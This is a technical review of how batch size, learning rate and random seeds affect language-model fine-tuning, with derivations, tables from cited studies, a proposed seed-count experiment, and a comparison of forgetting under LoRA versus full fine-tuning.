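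In fine-tuning, the best learning rate may hardly change as the batch size grows. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples for one epoch, mostly with LoRA. For the smaller Qwen models, the best rate rose by about 17% with each doubling of the batch size, and for the Llama models it did not rise. Retuning after quadrupling the batch would then multiply the learning rate by at most about 1.4. In the noise-dominated case, $\eta/\sqrt{B}$ falls to between 0.5 and 0.7 of its earlier value, so the weights travel less far. The paper also found that smaller batches, which take more steps, reached a lower loss. If a larger batch preserves old abilities better in such a comparison, the reason may simply be that the model changed less.

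### Many passes near a minimum

The argument works better once a run has reached a minimum of the loss. Gradient noise then pushes the weights away from the minimum and the slope pulls them back, so they fluctuate around it without making further progress. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculate how widely the weights spread when the learning rate is constant.

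With a single weight $w$, a minimum at 0 and curvature $h$, the average gradient is $hw$. Each step gives

$$w_{k+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,w_k - \eta\,\xi_k, \qquad \text{Var}(\xi_k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

where $\xi_k$ is the gradient noise, which this simplified model treats as independent from step to step. After many steps, the variance of the weight, $V$, stops changing. It must then be the same before and after a step:

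$$V = (1 - \eta h)^2\, V + \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}$$

Solving for $V$, and assuming that $\eta h$ is small, gives

$$V \approx \frac{\eta}{B} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{2h}$$

Quadrupling the batch size at the same learning rate cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the typical distance from the minimum. Unlike in the one-pass case, the larger batch does not reduce how much the model learns, because the average position is the minimum at any batch size. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter instead has the same effect on the variance. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size cancels the reduction in variance.

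McCandlish and his co-authors found evidence that $\eta/B$, which they call the temperature of training, matters in real networks. While training an image classifier and a small language model, they temporarily cut this ratio to a sixteenth by lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batch or doing some of both. In every case, the variance of the example gradients, divided by the squared length of the average gradient, rose about sixteenfold, as it should if the weights had settled closer to a minimum. This measure of noise returned to roughly its earlier value when they restored the original settings. The language model used Adam, so the pattern isn't limited to plain SGD.

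The formula for $V$ rests on strong assumptions. Mandt and his co-authors assume that the noise follows a bell curve and has constant variance, that the steps are short, and that the loss is quadratic around the minimum. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, tested the constant-variance assumption by moving the weights of untrained OLMo2 models in random directions. The variance grew with distance from the starting point, and grew faster in larger models. Their distances and starting points are those of pretraining, so the variance could change much less during a short fine-tuning run. Kühn and Rosenow's calculation suggests that the formula also greatly overestimates the spread in flat directions, where $h$ is small, because noise cancels within each epoch.

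Most fine-tuning runs also end too early for the formula to apply in every direction. A weight needs roughly $1/(\eta h)$ steps to lose the influence of its starting point, so a 334-step run can settle only where $\eta h$ is greater than about 1/334. O'Neill and his co-authors found that after about two epochs the loss on unseen examples began to rise while the quality of the answers did not improve, which gives developers a reason to stop there. Marek and colleagues suggest that language models are generally trained far from convergence, where small batches use computation efficiently. The formula is more likely to apply to the 20-epoch MedCalc runs, which took about 12,600 steps each.

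Even in long runs, the usual schedule removes much of the jitter, because it lowers the learning rate towards zero and $V$ falls with it at any batch size. If a large model can fit every training example perfectly, each example's gradient is also zero at the minimum, so no gradient noise remains to keep the weights moving.

### The critical batch size

At some point, making the gradient less noisy stops being worth the computation. McCandlish and colleagues estimate this point from the noise scale:

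$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\text{total variance of the example gradients}}{\text{squared length of the average gradient}}$$

If the learning rate is the best one for each batch size, the expected reduction in loss from one step is

$$\frac{\text{largest possible reduction}}{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

When noise in one example's gradient is ten times the signal for every weight, the noise scale is $10^2$, or 100 examples. If it stays at that value throughout a run, the formulas give:

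| Batch size | Noise ÷ signal in one gradient | Loss reduction per step, share of maximum | Steps needed, relative to minimum | Examples needed, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 14% | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 39% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 80% | 1.25 | 5 |

The critical batch size, here 100, is the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Runs with much smaller batches make similar progress per example, as in the one-pass model. When batches are much larger than the critical size, the gradient is already accurate and more examples barely improve it, so runs make similar progress per step.

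In the experiments, the noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. For the small language model, the critical size was about 700 tokens at the start of training and averaged 100,000 over the run. It rises because the average gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the noise does not shrink as much. The noise scale may be less reliable for current models, since Fazla and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which it predicted poorly.

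The critical batch size measures how efficiently a model learns the new task and gives no information about old ones. But the same analysis does support Joshi and colleagues' idea that large batches can stabilise aggressive updates. With plain SGD, the best learning rate is also proportional to $1/(1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B)$, and a rate more than twice the best one makes the loss rise on average. In the example, this limit is 2.8 times as high at batch size 64 as at 16. A learning rate between the two limits would therefore destabilise only the smaller-batch run. Below both limits, the larger batch has no such advantage. The numbers do not apply directly to Adam, which already scales its steps down when gradients are noisy.

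### Variance and bias

Variance is the scatter of results around their average, while bias is an error in the average itself. Averaging more examples reduces variance but cannot remove an error that all the examples share. For instance, every Science example is a multiple-choice question about chemistry. If learning to answer such questions makes the model worse at writing programs, nearly every gradient has a component in that harmful direction, and a batch of 64 estimates the direction more accurately than a batch of 16.

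The second-order formula for forgetting shows how much of the damage a larger batch could prevent. If fine-tuning moves a single weight by $m$ on average, with variance $v$ between runs, and the old loss has curvature $\kappa$, then

$$\text{average rise in old loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,(m^2 + v)$$

Noise adds to the average damage, but the effect may be small. If the standard deviation between runs is a fifth of the average change, $v$ is only 4% of $m^2$, and eliminating it would reduce the damage by about 4%. Larger batches could help more in weights that the new task does not push consistently in either direction, because $m$ is close to zero there and noise causes most of the movement. How much these weights contribute to forgetting in real models has to be measured.

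Vyas and colleagues prove a related result for a quadratic loss. With a fixed schedule and noise of constant variance, the average path of noisy SGD is exactly the path of noiseless gradient descent. More noise raises the expected loss only by scattering the runs more widely around that path.

They then tested whether real networks behave this way when they see each example only once. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text at batch size 64 and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps. The loss dropped sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as a run that had used 512 from the start, but shifted in time. After a similar switch, the model's predictions differed from those of a large-batch model about as much as two large-batch models differed from each other. The small batches had added noise that a few less noisy steps could remove,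 but had not led the model to a different solution.

Vyas and colleagues compared runs at equal numbers of steps, so the run at batch size 512 saw eight times as much text per step. Their results therefore do not show that a large batch gives a better model from the same data. When they trained on a small dataset for many epochs, large batches did well at first but levelled off at a worse loss on unseen data than small ones. The noise affected which solution the model reached there, so changing the batch size changed the average result as well as the variation between runs. The formula for the spread of the weights also applies best to many-epoch training, so a large batch could make runs both more similar and worse.

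Joshi and colleagues' results with three seeds suggest that most forgetting in their runs is bias. At the best setting for the bar-examination task, forgetting averaged 9.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.7. If it had been mostly variance, some runs should have shown much less forgetting.

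## Do runs with larger batches end up more alike?

Hardly any published work directly tests whether larger batches make fine-tuning runs of language models end up more alike. A proper test would repeat the same run with many random seeds at each of several batch sizes, and the closest examples come from pretraining. But several studies measure how much runs vary at a single batch size, and their results suggest how much a larger batch could reduce that variation.

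### How much fine-tuning runs vary

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught models to reason in Greek. They compared training recipes for weeks before checking how much the results varied by chance. To check, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of one of LoRA's two matrices. Each run trained a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion weights for one epoch at batch size 32 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

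| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Replies without the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores from the three runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7, wider than any difference between recipes that the researchers had been trying to explain. They estimate the benchmark's sampling error, which comes from testing on 1,000 particular questions, at ±3.4 points, and the variation from training at roughly twice that. The ratio is very uncertain, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

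Much of the drop in the bad run may come from a change in how the model answers. In one configuration, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model called them "unknown" instead, but did equally well on the other statements. Its other behaviour hardly varied. In all three runs it reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning was between 132 and 152 words.

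The variation also depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results from five seeds on each of several language-understanding tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 4.3 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.3 points for judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

Some of this spread is luck with particular test questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But the top quarter of runs on one half of the test images did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so the models were almost equally good even though they made different mistakes.

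If a run's mistakes on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on $n$ questions is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. That is 5.1 points on the 97 questions of the ToolUse test and 1.6 on 1,000 questions. A spread of several points on ToolUse could therefore be luck, whereas the 4.4 points in the Greek experiment probably reflect real differences between the models. (The comparison is rough, because the Greek score averages three subjects.)

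Jordan found two exceptions in which runs did differ in quality, which were fine-tuning BERT-large, an older language model, and testing on data of a different kind from the training data. Tests of prior capabilities deliberately use data unlike the fine-tuning data, so forgetting may vary between runs more than new-task accuracy does. Jordan also found that real differences between runs appeared once the learning rate was high enough for accuracy to begin falling. A lower learning rate may therefore make runs more alike as well as less damaging.

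Accuracy alone can miss differences between runs, just as it can miss forgetting. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) criticises earlier work for relying on the standard deviation of scores and examines measures that compare the models' predictions and internal representations.

### Where the differences come from

Most experiments on forgetting fine-tune a single pretrained copy of each model, so they cannot show how much the results depend on the pretraining seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models, which differed only in their seed, on statements about distances, angles and other relations between cities. They then taught each model a new kind of angle problem, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested the model on problems that mixed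 the two. Accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had similar pretraining losses and most did well on the familiar kind of problem.

To compare the effects of the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, they fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in accuracy on the mixed problems. That figure is inflated because they had chosen the seven models to cover the range from good to bad. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the figure was 73.6%.

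Someone who downloads a pretrained model can't control that part of the variance. The fine-tuning batch size can affect only the rest, which was small for most of the models Yang and Park examined closely. It was larger for models on the border between success and failure. Fine-tuning one of these with different seeds gave accuracies from 9% to 31%, while accuracies for one of the bad models stayed between 5% and 10%. All these runs used batch size 128, so they show how much variation a different batch size could affect, but not whether it would.

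The amount of variation between fine-tuning runs may depend little on how much randomness goes into them. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen reported that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights led to as much disagreement between finished models as changing the random seed. Jordan reproduced this but found that the result depends on the length of training.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested two larger sources of randomness. They pretrained five language models with 300 million weights for each of three conditions:

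| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Varying either source alone produced nearly as much spread as varying both. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to establish the exact figures, but the pattern fits the idea that training amplifies small differences until they reach a ceiling.

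Larger batches reduce noise, but the finished models may still differ just as much. Suppose the gap between two runs doubles every 20 steps until it reaches a ceiling. Halving the noise then delays the ceiling by 20 steps and leaves the final gap unchanged. Less noise would make the finished models more alike only if training ended before the gap stopped growing.

Fine-tuning runs may well end that early, because they are short and start from the same weights. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that such runs stay close together. Averaging the weights of models that had continued training from a shared pretrained model worked well, while averaging those of models pretrained separately from scratch produced a model that performed little better than chance. A larger batch is therefore more likely to make runs alike in fine-tuning than in pretraining from scratch.

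### Experiments that changed the batch size

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test needed for fine-tuning. The paper reports pretraining runs of a model with about 50 million weights, using five seeds per setting. The spread between seeds was up to three times as large at higher learning rates or smaller batches. This agrees with simplified models of training near a minimum, in which the variance of the weights depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. But with five seeds per setting, a threefold difference between two standard deviations is just short of significant at the 5% level.

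A larger batch has less noise to remove when the learning rate is lowered towards zero during training, as it usually is. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Straight to Zero* that lowering the rate spreads the influence on the final weights over more updates, so the noise averages out across steps instead of within each one. In their pretraining runs, five seeds gave very similar results except when the learning rate stayed constant at the highest values.

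In another pretraining study, the spread in loss between runs rose with batch size. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for many epochs on each of three random samples of text. The standard deviation of the loss across the samples was 0.0002 at batch size 32, 0.0008 at 64 and 0.0032 at 256. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only three runs at each batch size.

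But Min also changed other settings. The runs at batch size 256 used four times the learning rate of the runs at 32 and lasted 12 epochs instead of 20, so they took about a thirteenth as many steps. They also stopped at a higher loss. The three runs at each batch size differed in their training text, so the result is at most weak evidence about what happens when only the seed changes. All the spreads were tiny compared with the differences in average loss between batch sizes.

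The number of steps could well matter. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports runs with 25 seeds on each of three tasks, using only 1,000 training examples per task. Many more runs failed than with the full datasets. When the researchers kept the 1,000 examples but trained for as many steps as with the full datasets, the variance fell almost to its full-dataset level. They concluded that training for too few steps had caused most of the extra instability, and that having too little data had caused hardly any.

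At a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch could therefore make runs more alike by reducing the noise, but it also cuts the number of steps, which could make them less alike. BERT is much smaller than current models and needed a new output layer for each task, so short runs may be less of a problem today.

### Does batch size change what the model learns?

Batch size might also change the average result by leading training to a different kind of solution. In 2017, Keskar and colleagues argued that large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima of the training loss, while small-batch training tends to end in flat ones. They proposed that the gradient noise in small-batch training pushes the weights out of sharp minima. They used the difference in sharpness to explain why their large-batch models did worse on unseen data.

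Later researchers questioned whether sharpness measures anything meaningful. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by two weights in succession, $a$ and $b$, and that the ideal product is 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$$

At any minimum, the largest curvature is $a^2 + b^2$. With $a = b = 1$ it is 2, and with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ it is about 100, though both networks give the same output for every input. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) acknowledge this problem with sharpness in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* and say the evidence for sharpness measures that avoid it is mixed. They still consider ordinary sharpness useful, because methods that reduce it often improve results on unseen data.

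The objection is weaker for fine-tuned copies of one model, because they start with the same weights and do not move far. But they raise a different problem, because forgetting depends on the curvature of the loss on old tasks, and that loss may be steep where the chemistry loss is flat.

Cattaneo and Shigida calculate how noise steers training on average. They first analyse SGD with momentum, in which each step follows a fading sum of past gradients. If $\beta$ is the fraction of that sum kept at each step, the algorithm behaves approximately as if it were minimising

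$$\mathcal{L} + \eta\,\frac{\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2}\,\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{B}\cdot\frac{\beta}{2(1-\beta)(1+\beta)}\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance of the example gradients. Both added terms favour flatter regions. The last term comes from gradient noise and shrinks as the batch grows. With the common choice $\beta = 0.9$, it is larger than the middle term only if the batch size is less than a nineteenth of the noise scale. In the earlier example, with a noise scale of 100, that means batches of five or fewer.

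Adam is more complicated because its memory of past gradients can push training towards sharper regions. The effect depends on $\beta_2$, which sets how slowly past squared gradients fade from their running average. The theory predicts that a higher $\beta_2$ strengthens this push when batches are large but can counteract it when they are small. The change occurs at a batch size related to the noise scale. Cattaneo and Shigida report that experiments with small language models and a larger pretraining run support these predictions.

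A run that combines a large batch with the default $\beta_2$ of 0.999 may therefore end in a sharper region partly because of that default. This would be a reason to lower $\beta_2$ as the batch grows, which Marek and colleagues proposed for other reasons.

Min's experiments give the clearest sign that batch size can change what a language model learns. After tuning the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay (which shrinks the weights towards zero), Min got a loss of 2.977 on unseen text at batch size 64 and 3.124 at 512. Late in training, the run at 512 fitted its training text better than the run at 64 but did worse on unseen text, so underfitting alone doesn't explain the gap. Very small batches also did worse, and at batch size 16 the extra steps eventually led to overfitting.

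Min thinks the noise of smaller batches probably prevents some overfitting. An attempt to test this by adding artificial noise to large batches was inconclusive because training became unstable. These models were also trained from scratch and repeated their data for many epochs. The single-pass experiments by Vyas and colleagues may be a better guide to a short fine-tuning run. In those experiments, small batches added noise but did not lead to a different solution.

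### Rare examples in a large batch

With plain SGD and a low learning rate, a rare example contributes the same share of the total change over an epoch whatever the batch size, so larger batches don't average away its signal. If one example in a thousand teaches something unusual, it supplies a sixteenth of the gradient in a batch of 16 and a sixty-fourth in a batch of 64, but so does every other example in its batch.

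With Adam, the answer depends on how quickly the running averages fade. If they fade slowly, the divisor is nearly the same at every step, and the rare example again keeps its share. If they keep no memory of past batches, Adam moves each weight by the full learning rate in the direction given by the current batch. The rare example gets a full step of its own at batch size 1, but in a batch of 64 the other 63 examples can cancel its effect completely.

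Gradient clipping tends to have the opposite effect. Many training programs, including those used by Min and by Kim and colleagues, shrink any batch gradient whose length exceeds a set limit. If a rare example has an unusually large gradient, clipping would remove much of it in a batch of one, but in a batch of 64, averaging with 63 ordinary examples could bring the batch gradient under the limit.

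Rare examples can also protect old abilities. The full Greek training collection contains 5,211 English examples, about 4.4% of the total, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos included to limit forgetting. About 24% of random batches of 32 would contain no English, compared with 0.3% of batches of 128. This difference should matter most at high learning rates, where a few steps without English could do damage that later steps do not repair. Fine-tuning the same model on the same mixture at several batch sizes would test this.

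### An experiment that would settle the question

The deciding experiment would combine batch sizes with many seeds and compare runs at both equal data and equal steps. One design uses a task with about 21,400 training examples, of which some runs see only a quarter:

| Runs | Batch size | Steps | Examples seen, once each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 334 | 5,344 | Baseline |
| B | 64 | 84 | about 5,344 | Larger batch, same data |
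| C | 64 | 334 | 21,376 | Larger batch, same number of steps |
| D | 16, at half the learning rate | 334 | 5,344 | Shorter steps, same batch size |

Runs A, B and C would each use their own best learning rate, chosen with separate seeds so that lucky runs do not influence the comparison. A second version of B would keep A's learning rate. In the simplified model of Adam, the weights in D would move about as far as the weights in this second version. Comparing the two would therefore show whether a larger batch has any effect that a lower learning rate does not.

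The number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. The logarithm of a standard deviation estimated from $n$ runs has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$. If the true standard deviations at two batch sizes differ by a factor $r$, the number of seeds needed at each batch size is therefore about

$$n \approx 1 + \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}}}{\ln r}\right)^2$$

For a test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. The other term is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect and 1.28 for a 90% chance.

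| True fall in standard deviation | Seeds per batch size, 80% chance | Seeds per batch size, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 160 | about 210 |
| 29% (variance halved) | about 67 | about 89 |
| 50% | about 18 | about 23 |

Joshi and colleagues ran three seeds per setting. With so few, a test would detect a halving of the standard deviation between runs only about 9% of the time. But they also tested seven learning rates at each batch size. If the spread is similar across those rates, pooling them gives about as much information per task as 15 seeds at one setting, so reanalyzing the existing runs would be an easy first step.

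With 18 seeds each, groups A to D would need 72 runs and roughly twice the training computation of that sweep for the Science task, not counting the second version of B or the search for learning rates. These runs would also show whether batch size changes average forgetting. If the standard deviation is 1.7 points, as in the bar-examination runs, 18 seeds per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.6 points.

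These numbers apply if results follow a bell curve. If most runs do well and a few collapse, as may have happened in the Greek experiment, counting the collapses makes more sense. Detecting a drop in the collapse rate from one in three to one in six would take about 105 runs at each batch size.

The researchers should record forgetting separately for each old ability, the questions on which runs disagree, and the replies that the grader cannot read. They should also split each test in half, as Jordan did. If luck with individual questions is independent between the halves, the covariance of the two scores across runs estimates how much the models really differ. To support the claim that averaging more examples makes fine-tuned models more alike, a larger batch would have to reduce this covariance by more than the lower learning rate in D does.

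## How much LoRA forgets compared with full fine-tuning

Most of the forgetting described so far came from full fine-tuning. Many people use LoRA instead because it needs far less memory. LoRA can also cause forgetting, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged, because the model computes with the original weights and the trained addition together. An addition that suits the new task can still make the model's output worse on old inputs.

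### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $B$ is an $m \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times n$ matrix, and $r$ is the rank. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. At the start $A$ contains random numbers and $B$ contains zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before $BA$ was added.

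A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 entries, which is 0.8% of the full matrix. At rank 256 the share is 12.5%. LoRA saves a lot of memory because the computer stores gradients and Adam's running averages only for the weights it trains. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds as much computation per training pass as full fine-tuning.

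The rank $r$ limits how $BA$ can change the layer's output. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, one for each row of $A$ and the matching column of $B$. Each term adds its column of $B$ to the output, scaled by the dot product of the input and its row of $A$. At rank 16, LoRA can therefore change the output only by adding combinations of 16 fixed vectors, whereas full fine-tuning of the same matrix could use up to 4,096.

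### Learning less and forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. The training data were about 110,000 coding instructions with answers, the 395,000 mathematics problems of MetaMathQA, and two much larger plain-text datasets, one of Python code and one of web pages about mathematics. The paper measured learning with HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, or GSM8K, a school mathematics test. It measured old abilities by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

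After 20 billion tokens of Python code, both learning and forgetting rose with the rank (scores in percent):

| Method | HumanEval | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 62.6 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3 | 54.5 |

Because LoRA also learned less, it is more informative to pair runs that reached similar scores on the new task, even if they took different amounts of training:

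| Training data | LoRA, rank 256: length of run | New task | Old abilities | Full fine-tuning: length of run | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding instructions | 4 epochs | 49.8 | 63.1 | 8 epochs | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 16 epochs | 59.4 | 56.7 | 16 epochs | 59.9 | 55.9 |
| Python code | 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 |
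| Mathematics web pages | 16 billion tokens | 20.3 | 62.0 | 4 billion tokens | 22.4 | 62.9 |

LoRA's advantage is 18.5 points for coding instructions. For Python code, it is seven points when both methods train on the same amount of data, but about two when both have learned the same amount. On the mathematics web pages, full fine-tuning learned slightly more and forgot slightly less. Biderman and colleagues similarly conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

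The learning rate may explain part of the gap on coding instructions. In a two-epoch search, the best rate for full fine-tuning was $5 \times 10^{-5}$ on the coding instructions and $10^{-5}$ on the mathematics problems. The optimiser was Lion, which moves every weight by about the full learning rate at each step, so a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ changes the weights more than it would with Adam. Biderman and colleagues chose the rates that scored best on the new task. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have forgotten much less, possibly with little loss on the new task, since two other rates on code and three on mathematics scored at least 90% as well as the best. For LoRA, no other rate came that close.

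An experiment on a broader dataset gave a similar result. The Tülu 2 collection mixes conversations, science, mathematics and code. Full fine-tuning on it used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for LoRA. After two epochs, the fully fine-tuned model scored 66.0% on the old abilities, and the LoRA models scored 64.9% to 65.3%. The fully fine-tuned model also scored higher on conversation, knowledge and mathematics. By the sixth epoch, its score on the old abilities had fallen to 62.1%, below every LoRA model, so its advantage depended on stopping training early.

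All these figures for old abilities come from multiple-choice tests. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, scores on these kinds of tests fell far less than scores on tests that require a written reply, so the comparison may miss much of the damage from either method.

Limited storage capacity explains only some of the cases in which LoRA learned less. Thinking Machines Lab uses a low estimate of two bits of storage per weight and estimates that typical training text contains at most about one bit of information per token. LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B has about three million weights at rank 1 and therefore about 48 million at rank 16, enough to store nearly 100 million bits. The coding instructions contain 73 million tokens and should fit, yet rank 16 reached only 35.8% on HumanEval after four epochs, compared with 49.8% at rank 256. The 20 billion tokens of Python code would exceed even the capacity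 of rank 256, which is about 1.5 billion bits.

### Less forgetting at equal accuracy

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small, older model that fills in missing words, on six classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a review is positive. They trained LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64 and brought both methods to about the same accuracy. On the sentence-pair task, for example, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% and the LoRA models 86.8% to 87.4%. On all six tasks, full fine-tuning raised the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text more than LoRA did.

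So poorer learning doesn't fully explain LoRA's advantage, at least on easy tasks with a small model. But the same paper reports three situations in which LoRA forgets more.

A high learning rate can make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA on the sentence-pair task at several rates. After five epochs, the models had similar accuracy on the new task, but those trained at higher rates had forgotten more. At the highest rates, they had forgotten more than the fully fine-tuned model. High rates are common in practice. Shuttleworth and colleagues note that the tutorials for the most popular LoRA software use $10^{-3}$ or more.

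Forgetting also depends on $\alpha$. In their main experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, so the factor $\alpha/r$ was always 2. When they fixed $\alpha$ at 8 instead, the models did about as well on the new tasks but forgot more. At rank 64, this lowers $\alpha/r$ from 2 to 1/8, so a smaller multiplier does not necessarily reduce forgetting.

LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues taught RoBERTa the six tasks one after another. After each task, they added the trained product $BA$ permanently to the weights and started again with a new pair of matrices. LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster at every rank, and low ranks did worst. The researchers attribute this to intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions in the weight matrices that resemble none of the original ones and accumulate from task to task. They recommend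 keeping a separate LoRA addition for each task, which is easy because the additions are small.

### LoRA's learning rate

The same learning rate has a different effect in LoRA than in full fine-tuning, because it controls changes to $A$ and $B$ and only indirectly changes to $W'$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole weight matrix. With plain SGD, the first step of each method changes that matrix by

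$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta\, G, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^\top A$$

Only $B$ changes in LoRA's first step, because $A$ has no effect on the output while $B$ is zero. The size of the resulting weight change depends on the learning rate $\eta$, $\alpha$, the rank $r$ and the random starting values of $A$. With Adam, which ignores the overall size of the gradient, this first change is proportional to $\alpha\eta/r$ and to those starting values.

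LoRA does best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested a range of rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models, using Tülu 3 data, and fitted a ratio of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, preliminary results suggest a ratio nearer 15. LoRA starts slowly because changes to $A$ hardly matter until $B$ has grown, so short runs need a higher rate to compensate. Thinking Machines Lab has no good explanation for the factor of ten. Under its best theoretical argument, the ratio would be 64 for a model with a hidden size of 4,096 at the usual $\alpha$ of 32, and would vary with model size, but the measured ratio stays near ten.

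The best learning rate hardly depends on the rank if $\alpha$ is fixed. LoRA then adds $\alpha$ times the average of $r$ similar terms to the weights, so the expected first step does not depend on $r$. Between ranks 4 and 512, the best rate changed by a factor of less than two. Biderman and colleagues instead raised $\alpha$ in proportion to the rank, which makes the addition a sum that grows with the rank. They had to halve the learning rate at rank 256 to keep training stable. A LoRA learning rate therefore means little unless the paper also gives $\alpha$ and the rank.

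The tenfold rule comes from results on the new task. Full fine-tuning had its best balance on Joshi and colleagues' chemistry task at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. If the rule held there, LoRA would learn well at about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, but it might forget more than full fine-tuning did.

Using one learning rate for both methods can therefore produce misleading results. Marek and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, stopping when the loss on unseen mathematics began to rise. They chose a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to keep forgetting low and used it for every method. By the tenfold rule, LoRA at that rate resembles full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$, so it is unsurprising that LoRA learned less.

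LoRA's greater forgetting is harder to explain, because a learning rate too low to learn well should also do little damage to old abilities. LoRA may have trained for longer, since a slowly improving run takes more steps before its loss starts to rise. The result does show that a method can learn less without forgetting less. But it does not show how LoRA behaves at a suitable learning rate, and it comes from a model about a thirty-fifth the size of Llama 2 7B.

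### LoRA and large batches

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at several batch sizes on 10,000 examples of worked reasoning. At batch size 32, LoRA's loss on the new task was slightly higher, and the gap narrowed during training. At larger batch sizes, the gap was wider and did not close. Raising the rank did not help, so a lack of capacity cannot be the reason. The lab suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to train than one full matrix. LoRA's slow start may also contribute, because at a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch leaves fewer steps for $B$ to grow.

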